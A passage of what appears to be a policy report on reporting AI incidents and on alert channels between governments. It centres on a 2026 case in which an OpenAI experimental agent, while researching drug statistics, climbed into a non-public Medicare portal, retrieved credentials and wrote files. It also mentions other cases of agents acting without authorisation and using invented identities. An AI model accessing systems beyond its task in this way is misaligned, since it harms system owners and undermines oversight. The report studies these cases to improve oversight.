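A compulsory investigation would cost more and take longer than one the company invited, and some evidence would stay secret. But the investigator could follow the evidence into areas that the company would have left out. If the incident crossed a border, the investigator should also have to take questions from the affected state. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own systems, but a small clinic or a volunteer abroad might have no logs and no staff to interpret them.

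Two other recommendations, more reliable identification of agents and rules on which data developers must keep, would have helped in the RubyGems case. If each agent had carried a mark identifying its developer, the registry could have contacted OpenAI in May. Preserved logs might then have settled what the agents tried to do, which the company and the researchers still disputed four months later. Under the Code, companies are to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, but this does little to preserve records of an event that the company never classified as serious.

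Kara also proposes pilot schemes for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission offers a little of this protection. Safe harbours should not cover concealment or a refusal to fix the fault. They may matter less in the American states, where the penalties are small. In Illinois, failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of its revenue.

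Finally, companies would have to plan how to fix a failure, regulators would check that they had fixed it, and other developers would learn the lessons. The EU already asks for corrective measures and an analysis of the cause, but does not require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry. The states' anonymised summaries could share some of them, but will not cover breakouts if no breakout counts as a critical safety incident.

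### Where to set the threshold

Lawmakers must choose how serious an event has to be before a company is required to report it. If the threshold is high, officials receive few reports and have time to read each one. Companies do not have to explain every odd laboratory result, and a report is a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

The main drawback of waiting for harm before requiring a report is that authorities learn of problems too late. In draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. These patterns often consist of events that look minor individually. The California Legislature had a similar aim in *SB 53* (2025), writing that reporting lets the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". But the definition it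 adopted mostly covers cases in which someone has already been hurt.

A low reporting threshold can produce many false alarms. Suppose developers notice 1,000 unusual events a year, ten of which reveal a dangerous fault. If developers must report only events that cause serious harm, the authorities receive four reports, three of them about dangerous faults, and miss the other seven faults. If developers must report any unauthorised action outside a test environment, the authorities receive 200 reports, which cover nine of the ten faults, but the other 191 reports, or about 96%, are false alarms.

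If each report takes two officials a week to examine, the 200 reports require 400 person-weeks of work. The AI Office's roughly 40 safety staff, at 45 working weeks each, have 1,800 person-weeks a year, so the reports would take up about 22% of their time. A state office with five people has only 225 person-weeks a year and could not examine them all. Overworked officials might then skim an important report.

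A low threshold can also make companies reluctant to look for problems. The reporting periods start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents less will have less to report. A company's lawyers may also advise its researchers not to write down suspicions. A law with a low threshold therefore needs a separate duty to monitor and some protection for companies that report promptly.

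The incidents of 2026 are a reason to set a low threshold for a first, short notice. Agents repeatedly entered or misused other people's systems without causing the kind of harm that must be reported under the American laws. In at least one case, OpenAI's account and the researchers' still conflicted months later. If only harmful incidents must be reported, the authorities have no reliable way to learn about such behaviour before it causes a disaster.

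Officials do not need to examine every notice in depth. A law could require a one-page notice within 72 hours whenever an agent acts on an outsider's system without permission, a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals its weights, whether or not anybody has been hurt. A full report and an independent investigation would follow only if serious harm occurred or officials judged that it nearly had. If each of the 200 notices took half a day to read, and officials examined the 20 most worrying in full, the work would fall from 400 weeks to 60. The five-person office could manage that, but it might still miss a serious incident if it chose the wrong 20.

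The notice should also name every country where the company knows or suspects that people or systems were affected. Otherwise, the authority receiving it might not realise that another government needs a warning. The company may not warn that government promptly itself. OpenAI, for example, waited a month to tell the Australian government about a breach of its Medicare statistics portal.

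## Warning the affected country: the Medicare portal case

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the Australian government agency Services Australia. The website published totals for health spending and drug subsidies under Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The public learned of the access 97 days later. Ministers later released much of the correspondence, which makes it possible to trace the delay.

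### What the agent was doing

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and did not intend to release it. The company published its account and an apology on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), which reproduces much of that account, the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. The model had difficulty finding them, gained access to a non-public part of the service and kept searching there.

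Nobody had told the agent to break in. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high and that the agent had climbed.

OpenAI also found activity on websites run by the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Attempts to get past the institute's access controls failed. The Medicare portal case is the most serious of the Australian cases OpenAI described and has the clearest timeline.

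### Where the 97 days went

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs the events from these documents. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Delay |
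|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 days to detect it |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 more days to notify |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff first see the email | About 36 hours, part of the nine days below |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness exists | |
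| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Nine days inside government |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | Five days to publication |

The documents give only the latest possible date for OpenAI's discovery of the breach. If the company found it on 5 August, for example, detection took 47 days and notification another 36. The email came 83 days after the breach, whatever the discovery date.

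The tabled documents largely agree with earlier press reports. OpenAI had said publicly that it found the activity in mid-August, and according to the documents it had recorded the activity internally by 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, had already said that staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September.

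The main discrepancy is one day. Several reports, including Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), count 84 days because they start from 18 June, the date Albanese gave. The agent entered the portal early on the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The email arrived on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in the United States. The gap is 83 days on either country's calendar, and the figure of 84 combines an American start date with an Australian end date.

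### Why each stage took so long

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach because it did not look for it until after the Hugging Face incident in July. It then reviewed records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Australian agencies did not notice the breach either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

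Kwon said OpenAI waited the next 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. A premature warning can waste the recipient's time, and a company that searches billions of runs will find false leads. But OpenAI's account was still unreliable after the wait. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Eighteen days later, it said the model had retrieved credentials. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

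The delay also gave others time to exploit the same weakness, which still existed when Services Australia checked in September. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, has said that AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). If he is roughly right, a month's delay can matter a great deal, although there is no public evidence that anyone else got in.

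The nine-day delay inside government had several causes. OpenAI had emailed an address Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email on a Friday afternoon, began checking the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. That day the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. The news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the response to major incidents.

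The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, helps explain those four days. It found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks but had not designed them for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early. They handled the email as a report of a software flaw, which mainly concerns the people who can fix it. It was also news that a foreign company's AI had acted without permission on a government system, which ministers needed to know even though they had no part in the repair.

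An earlier audit had suggested that the agency might struggle. The Australian National Audit Office found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

The last five days are the easiest to defend. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, two days before the announcement. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried the company might go public first. Still, OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email 12 days earlier, and Services Australia first contacted the company for details on the day of the briefing, according to Bot Mutiny.

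### What is agreed and what was in dispute

OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the agent reached non-public files and that there is no evidence it accessed individual patients' records. The lack of evidence does not rule out such access, but the portal held aggregate data, which makes it less likely. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", and it has since become public.

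Albanese and OpenAI at first appeared to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything. On 24 September Albanese said it had written files to an internal server. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and a forensic investigation was still under way. But OpenAI had told Services Australia by email two weeks earlier that the model had created a small test file on the server. On 28 September OpenAI acknowledged publicly that the model had written files. The apparent dispute arose largely because the company had told the agency more than it had told the public.

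That resolution is not based on any published forensic finding. The government released the review's recommendations on 10 November but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The executive summary of the review's report does not give a forensic result either. The written files are no longer in dispute because OpenAI has admitted to them. The credentials are more serious because credentials can open other systems, and the main public evidence about them is OpenAI's own account, which changed within 18 days.

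### Testing remedies against the dates

The table shows when the warning would have arrived if Australian law had required OpenAI to report unauthorised access within a fixed time of discovering it, even when it caused no serious harm, and the company had complied. It assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, except where noted, and that the news still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

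| Change | Warning arrives | Prime minister's office hears | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual events) | 10 September | 19 September | 0 |
| 72-hour reporting duty | 15 August | 24 August | 26 |
| 24-hour reporting duty | 13 August | 22 August | 28 |
| Detection within three days, but still 29 days to notify | 21 July | 30 July | 51 |
| Detection within three days and a 24-hour duty | 23 June | 2 July | 79 |

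The choice between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline, which lawmakers elsewhere have treated as important, would have made a difference of two days. Either deadline would have removed most of the 29-day delay but none of the 54 days before it. Faster detection would have saved more time. Three days is a realistic benchmark for detection, because the British institute's security monitoring raised an alert about three days after its own test agents first acted against outsiders in July.

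The law would therefore also need to require monitoring of agents that can reach the internet during training and testing. OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

#### A known contact address

If OpenAI had written to an office that reads its messages at all hours, staff could have started on Thursday morning instead of Friday afternoon. The actual checks began on a Monday and ended the next day, so with the same amount of work the agency might have confirmed the weakness by Friday 11 September, four days sooner. A message to an address for AI incidents might also have reached people who would recognise that this was more than a software flaw.

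But a better address would not have made OpenAI write earlier, and the company already had better contacts than a public inbox. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

#### A duty on the host state

A duty on the US government to pass on warnings would have helped only if OpenAI had first told American officials, which no federal law clearly required. If both duties had existed, with 24 hours for each step, Australia would have heard by 14 August. That is 27 days sooner than it did, but one day later than under a 24-hour duty to warn Australia directly.

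The duty would have helped most after the warning arrived, because American officials would probably have contacted a national cyber agency or the foreign ministry, which could have told the prime minister's office much sooner than Services Australia did. It would also help if a developer failed to warn the affected state. However, officials in the host state have their own reasons to hold back a finding about an American company, so it would be safer to use this route alongside a direct warning than in place of one.

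#### Earlier involvement of the Australian institute

Services Australia could have called the AI Safety Institute as soon as staff read the email. The institute could not force OpenAI to answer questions, but the company had already offered to answer them. People who know how developers train agents would have had reason to ask what task the agent had, what else it did and which other Australian systems it had reached. OpenAI had identified activity on the other sites in mid-August, so it could have answered the last question at once. If the institute had arranged a briefing for Monday 14 September, the government would have understood the incident eight days sooner.

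The institute could hardly have prevented the breach through its ordinary work. Even a good agreement on testing models before release would probably not have covered this model, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

### How Australia responded

The government set up a taskforce and, on the day of the announcement, published the terms for the rapid review. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to examine whether existing laws, reporting duties, escalation procedures and arrangements with AI companies were adequate. The AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that took part. By 29 September the government had also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

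The review called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including staff exchanges with frontier developers and closer work between the AI Safety Institute and the cyber agencies. The review also proposed options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company criminally liable for not stopping certain conduct. It was still unclear in November whether the breach had violated any existing Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

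The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations neither create a duty to report nor set a date for one. Albanese wants a firmer law that would require developers to report serious incidents to the government quickly, secure their models at every stage of development, let outside experts test them and publish safety plans. A new regulator could impose large fines, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out independent tests. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so for now the next warning will again depend largely on the developer's judgement.

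The planned law would probably have covered the Medicare breach, because the government wants companies to report both serious harm and "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The requirement for security during development could also speed up detection, if the final rules include monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

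The standards' reach abroad is less certain. They would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, which gives the government some leverage over OpenAI. But an agent from a developer with no business there could still enter an Australian website, and the regulator would have little leverage over that developer. To increase its leverage, the review recommends that Australia encourage frontier developers to set up research and training there. A country with a smaller market would attract fewer of them. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, and an Australian law would not cover most of those warnings.

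## Building an alert channel between governments

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for about 36 hours. For nuclear accidents and epidemics, governments have tried to prevent such delays by settling in advance who receives a warning, what triggers it and how quickly it has to go out. They would need to make the same decisions for AI before an incident, because there is little time to negotiate during one.

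### The parts of a channel

A notification is a formal warning about an incident. A focal point is a named office, reachable at all hours, that sends and receives notifications for its country. The table lists each part of an alert channel with a workable choice for AI.

| Part | What governments must decide | A workable choice for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | Which office sends and receives warnings | One office per country with a duty officer at night and the authority to wake a minister |
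| Trigger | How serious an event must be, and whether near misses count | Any unauthorised or dangerous behaviour that affects another country, even without serious harm |
| Clock | How long the sender has, and when the time starts | 24 hours from when the government first hears of the event |
| Content | What the notice must include | Consequences, times, affected systems and advice, but no account of how to repeat the event |
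| Authentication | How the recipient knows that the notice is real | A digital signature, and a call back to a number already on file |
| Duty to reply | What the two sides owe each other afterwards | Acknowledgement within two hours and answers to questions within 24 |
| Confidentiality | Who else may see the notice | A main part for anyone who needs to act, and a restricted annex |

A weakness in one part of an alert channel can undo a good choice in another. A 24-hour limit does little if the trigger is vague, because the deadline does not apply until officials decide that an event counts. A fast channel without authentication can be dangerous. An agent could use invented identities, as Mythos 5 did in the British institute's July test, to send a false warning that persuades a hospital to shut down its software.

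National cyber agencies and crisis centres are better suited than an evaluation body to be the focal point for alerts, because a warning may arrive at 3 am, and the office that receives it must be open and able to get other agencies to act. The evaluation body's staff understand the models, so they should be on call to explain what the warning means and what to ask the developer.

### How states report nuclear accidents

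On 28 April 1986, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination from the Chernobyl reactor, which had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not yet announced the accident. By September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The Convention covers accidents at reactors and several other kinds of nuclear site, whether a state or a company under its jurisdiction runs them. If radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state, the responsible state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states that are or may be affected, though the Convention does not set a deadline in hours.

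Article 5 lists what the state must report if it has the information, including the time, place and nature of the accident, the expected spread, the weather, radiation measurements, and protective measures. The state must also give the "assumed or established" cause, so it need not wait until investigators are certain. It must send updates as the situation develops. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

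If an affected state asks for more information, the notifying state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Each country names a point of contact that is available at all times. The Convention sets no method for authenticating messages, but the IAEA runs a protected website for the official contacts and regularly tests those contacts in exercises.

The format of a notice can matter as much as its speed. When coolant leaked at Slovenia's Krško nuclear plant in June 2008, Slovenian officials alerted neighbouring countries quickly but used a form meant for exercises, so Austria was at first told the event was a drill.

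The Convention does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

#### A separate scale for severity

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) helps officials explain to the public how serious an event is. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated level 0. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how many of its safeguards still worked.

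That last criterion lets them rate near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid at one spot. No radiation escaped, so the Convention did not require a warning to other countries, but the event was serious enough to be rated level 3.

AI officials could use a similar scale to compare incidents, but they should not wait for a final rating before warning anyone. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 within a day, on 12 March 2011, raised the rating to 5 six days later, and did not reach the correct level, 7, until 12 April.

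#### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The amounts in most of Europe were too small to endanger health. The IAEA asked its members for information, but no government reported an accident that could explain the readings. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded from the measurements that the ruthenium probably came from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russian authorities denied that Mayak was the source.

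Other countries could detect the release and estimate where it came from, but the Convention gave them no way to force an explanation. The state responsible could also argue that it had no duty to report under the Convention, because the levels abroad were harmless. When a duty to report depends on harm in another country, and the state responsible judges that harm, it has an easy reason not to report.

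### How states report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) last rewrote in full in 2005, have a more precise trigger. When officials learn of an unusual health event on their territory, they ask four questions:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
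- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of this assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. Each country has a national focal point that WHO can reach at all times.

The 24 hours begin when the government has assessed the event, not when a doctor sees the first patient. The Regulations separately expect national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government can take three days and still be on time. The same rule could be slow for AI. If a developer had 72 hours to tell its government, and the government then had 48 hours to assess the report and 24 to send a warning, the affected state might wait six days. If the government's 24 hours began when it received the developer's report, the longest wait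 would be four days.

WHO can consider reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as doctors or news articles, and ask that government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to send a first reply or at least acknowledge the request. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

The early days of Covid-19 tested this procedure. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a statement about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the disease-alert service ProMED carried a similar report. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day, and they supplied some on 3 January. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

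Outside reports therefore got WHO's attention quickly, but they could not replace the evidence that the Chinese authorities and laboratories held. A requirement to reply within a day also does not oblige a government to reveal everything important.

### What carries over to AI

With few changes, governments could adopt the continuous contact points, the permission to report an assumed cause, and the updates. They could also copy WHO's power to ask for verification. In the RubyGems dispute, for example, an affected country's focal point could have asked the American one to confirm or deny the researchers' claim within a day. The US government would then have had to ask OpenAI.

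AI incidents are harder to detect from abroad than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. Radiation sets off monitors in other countries, and infected travellers turn up in foreign hospitals. An AI agent may leave only a few ordinary-looking entries in a server's records, and Australian agencies did not notice the Medicare breach. An alert channel for AI incidents therefore depends much more on developers, who have to monitor their models and tell a government what they find. The reporting laws for developers determine much of the information that governments can share through the channel.

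An AI incident also has no single location. The Health Regulations make the country where an event occurs responsible for notification. That would make little sense if an American model used by a Chilean company disrupted a Dutch port. The nuclear Convention's rule works better because it covers the activities of companies under a state's jurisdiction. The host state would have the main duty to warn, and the user's country could add what it knew.

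The IAEA and WHO pass warnings on to many countries at once, but AI has no equivalent body. Connecting each of 24 countries directly to every other would take 276 links (24 × 23 / 2), while connecting them all through a shared hub would take 24.

The four health questions also need some changes. An AI version could ask whether the event caused serious harm or narrowly avoided it, whether the model's behaviour was unexpected or unauthorised, whether people or systems in another country are affected, and whether it could continue or recur before someone fixes it. Governments would send a notice if they answered yes to the third question and at least one other, and would also telephone at once if they answered yes to all four.

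| Event | Serious or narrowly avoided harm? | Unexpected or unauthorised? | Another country affected? | Could continue or recur? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in Kenyan clinics (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notice and immediate call |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No known serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, the weakness remained | Notice |
| British institute's test, July 2026 | Yes, narrowly avoided | Yes | Probably | Not once the runs had stopped | Notice |
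| Payroll error at one Canadian firm (invented) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No notice |

This threshold is low and would produce many notices, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to inform. Focal points could keep the number manageable by combining related events into one notice per country.

### The channel between the US and China

The US and China are trying to set up their own channel. In their last attempt at regular talks on AI, officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, and attributes this mainly to its staffing.

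On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described the proposal as a communication channel, not a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that issue.

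The two governments announced an agreement days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, but they described it differently. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government referred to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government put it in November.

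The different names may reflect only President Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But the difference could cause trouble if a final agreement does not settle it. American officials might decide that an experimental agent searching for drug statistics is not superintelligence, while their Chinese counterparts expect a warning about it.

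Bessent later said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Such a channel would cover an American AI agent in a Chinese company's system. It might not cover a Chinese open-weight model that criminals in a third country have altered, because Chinese officials could reasonably say that the model was no longer theirs.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. The early arrangements do not make clear which agency would be the contact point on each side. Treasury Secretary Bessent has spoken for the American side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce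 ministry, the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Trade negotiators can set up a channel, but they are poorly placed to run it at night or to interpret a model's activity logs.

At the same summit, the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could help if an AI incident involves armed forces, but officials still need to know which channel to use when they cannot tell whether an intrusion is military.

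Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise. It said the November talks should settle which events the two sides must report, how soon, what information they must share and what should happen if one of them does not comply. It also said the talks had to define a "major risk", since the two sides could hardly coordinate without a common definition.

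The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

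Neither remark settled how the channel would work. A commentary by Gilad Abiri, published in Caixin on 24 November, still carried a caption saying that the next dialogue was due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced an outcome, or even that the meeting had taken place.

### Singapore's voluntary pilot

At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries test a less urgent system for sharing reports of serious AI failures and near misses. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) summarises the remarks, which Wong's office published.

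Participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, test the process, and decide whether a broader arrangement could work. They would take part voluntarily and respect security and commercial concerns in any exchange. Wong compared the idea to aviation, where investigators use reports of near misses to improve safety.

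The pilot's main advantage is that governments, businesses and other users would contribute reports. Most information about frontier models' safety comes from their developers, who may never hear about a problem in a particular workplace. A nurse in Nairobi could report a dangerous dose even if the developer's monitoring showed nothing unusual. Some users will misidentify the cause, though, since a wrong dose could come from the model, the clinic's records or the software between them.

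The pilot would be a system for learning rather than an alarm, because Wong set no deadline for reports and proposed no duty to act on them. But it could produce the common categories that the US and China still lack, and small countries could help write them. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised further expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

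### A rapid response network of evaluation bodies

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a faster system with binding duties. The article responds to what happened in December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network where people used it. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

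Under the proposal, evaluation bodies in Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada would form a standing network with China, and would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border. Governments would also make notification agreements requiring each to respond within its existing legal powers. All parties would accept the same minimum duty to respond, so that no country could ignore a warning.

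The duty to respond is the proposal's most useful part. In the Grok case, regulators around the world knew about the images within days, but each could act only in its own country, so sending them all the same data a day earlier would have changed little.

The case for having evaluation bodies handle the response itself is less convincing. In the Grok case, Britain's communications regulator and French investigators had the legal powers, while most evaluation bodies can only advise. The proposal would build on the International Network, which India and China have not joined. Kenya has joined but is not on the article's list. If the new network included only countries with large laboratories, it would leave out many places where harm might first appear.

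Just Security points to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime as a better model for an alert channel. Its members keep contact points open around the clock so that police can ask one another for urgent help. An AI network could work similarly, with evaluation bodies interpreting evidence for offices that can act on it.

| Part | US-China channel | Singapore's pilot | Just Security's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
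| Focal point | Not announced | Not specified | Evaluation bodies |
| Trigger | "Incidents", not defined | Serious failures and near misses | Harm from AI that crosses a border |
| Clock | "Swiftly", with no figure | None | 24 to 48 hours |
| Content | Not announced | For participants to agree | "Incident data", not defined |
| Authentication | Not announced | Secure methods to be explored | Not specified |
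| Duty to reply | Not announced | None | Response within existing powers, with a common minimum |
| Confidentiality | Not announced | Protection for security and commercial secrets | Not specified |

### Whether a warning could do harm

Several Chinese and American experts worry that governments could mistake an AI accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that governments that distrust each other could read AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China has the same worry about malfunctioning AI systems and recommends communication channels as one remedy. Their concern is mainly about the incident itself, which the other government may discover even without a warning. A prompt explanation gives its officials an alternative to assuming they were attacked.

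The US and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning for nuclear weapons, a far more dangerous technology. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate one and create a risk of war.

A government could still abuse the channel by launching a cyber attack and then reporting it as an accident. To make this harder, a notice should include details that the recipient can compare with its own records, such as exact times and the accounts involved. The recipient can also check whether the activity stopped when the sender said it did. Neither check proves that the incident was an accident, so the recipient should treat the notice as evidence and continue its own investigation.

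#### Fear of blame

Officials may also avoid sending a warning because it could look like an admission of fault. An agreement can state that a warning is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the European Commission has said about developers' reports, but it cannot easily protect the sender from political or economic consequences. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, even though South Africa had followed the reporting rules.

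AI agreements should therefore discourage automatic penalties for reporting a fault promptly. A country could promise, for example, not to ban a product solely because its host state reported a fault, as long as the developer was fixing it. The promise should not prevent a ban if the product remained dangerous, or protect a developer that had concealed the problem.

#### Secrets and rivals

A rival could learn from a notice how to attack a system or how capable an unreleased model is. The sender can leave out most of this information, since an affected state rarely needs it to protect itself. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the US and China might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

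An alert unavoidably discloses some information. If the US warns China that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials learn that an American model can do this. But they could find the intrusion themselves, and would then learn the same thing without an explanation. The argument for secrecy is stronger if the intrusion left no trace and the weakness is still unpatched in other countries. In that case, the sender could warn the affected operator first and delay the wider notice until a fix was available.

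#### Silence when it matters most

The hardest problem is that a government can withhold the most important warnings. No alert channel would have forced the country where the ruthenium cloud originated to identify itself, and a host state might also stay silent if an incident embarrassed its leading AI company or exposed a secret programme. Yuyuan Tantian's demand for consequences is reasonable, but neither the US nor China is likely to accept punishment from the other.

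Governments can make it harder for a country to stay silent about an incident. They could require developers to warn affected states directly, so that a single ministry could not block the warning. Focal points could accept reports from victims and researchers and send verification requests with a deadline for reply. Regular exercises would also help, as would routine reports of minor events, because a country that files them every month will attract attention if it stops. These measures would work best for accidents that both sides want to contain, and would offer much less protection against a government that has decided to deceive.

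### A specimen notice

The notice below uses the earlier invented case of a freight company's agent. It gives the consequences and leaves out the method of entry.

| Field | Notice |
|---|---|
| Status | **Real event, not an exercise.** First notice; details may change. |
| From and to | US focal point to Dutch focal point, with a copy to Chile |
| Sent | 14 March 2027, 02:30 UTC |
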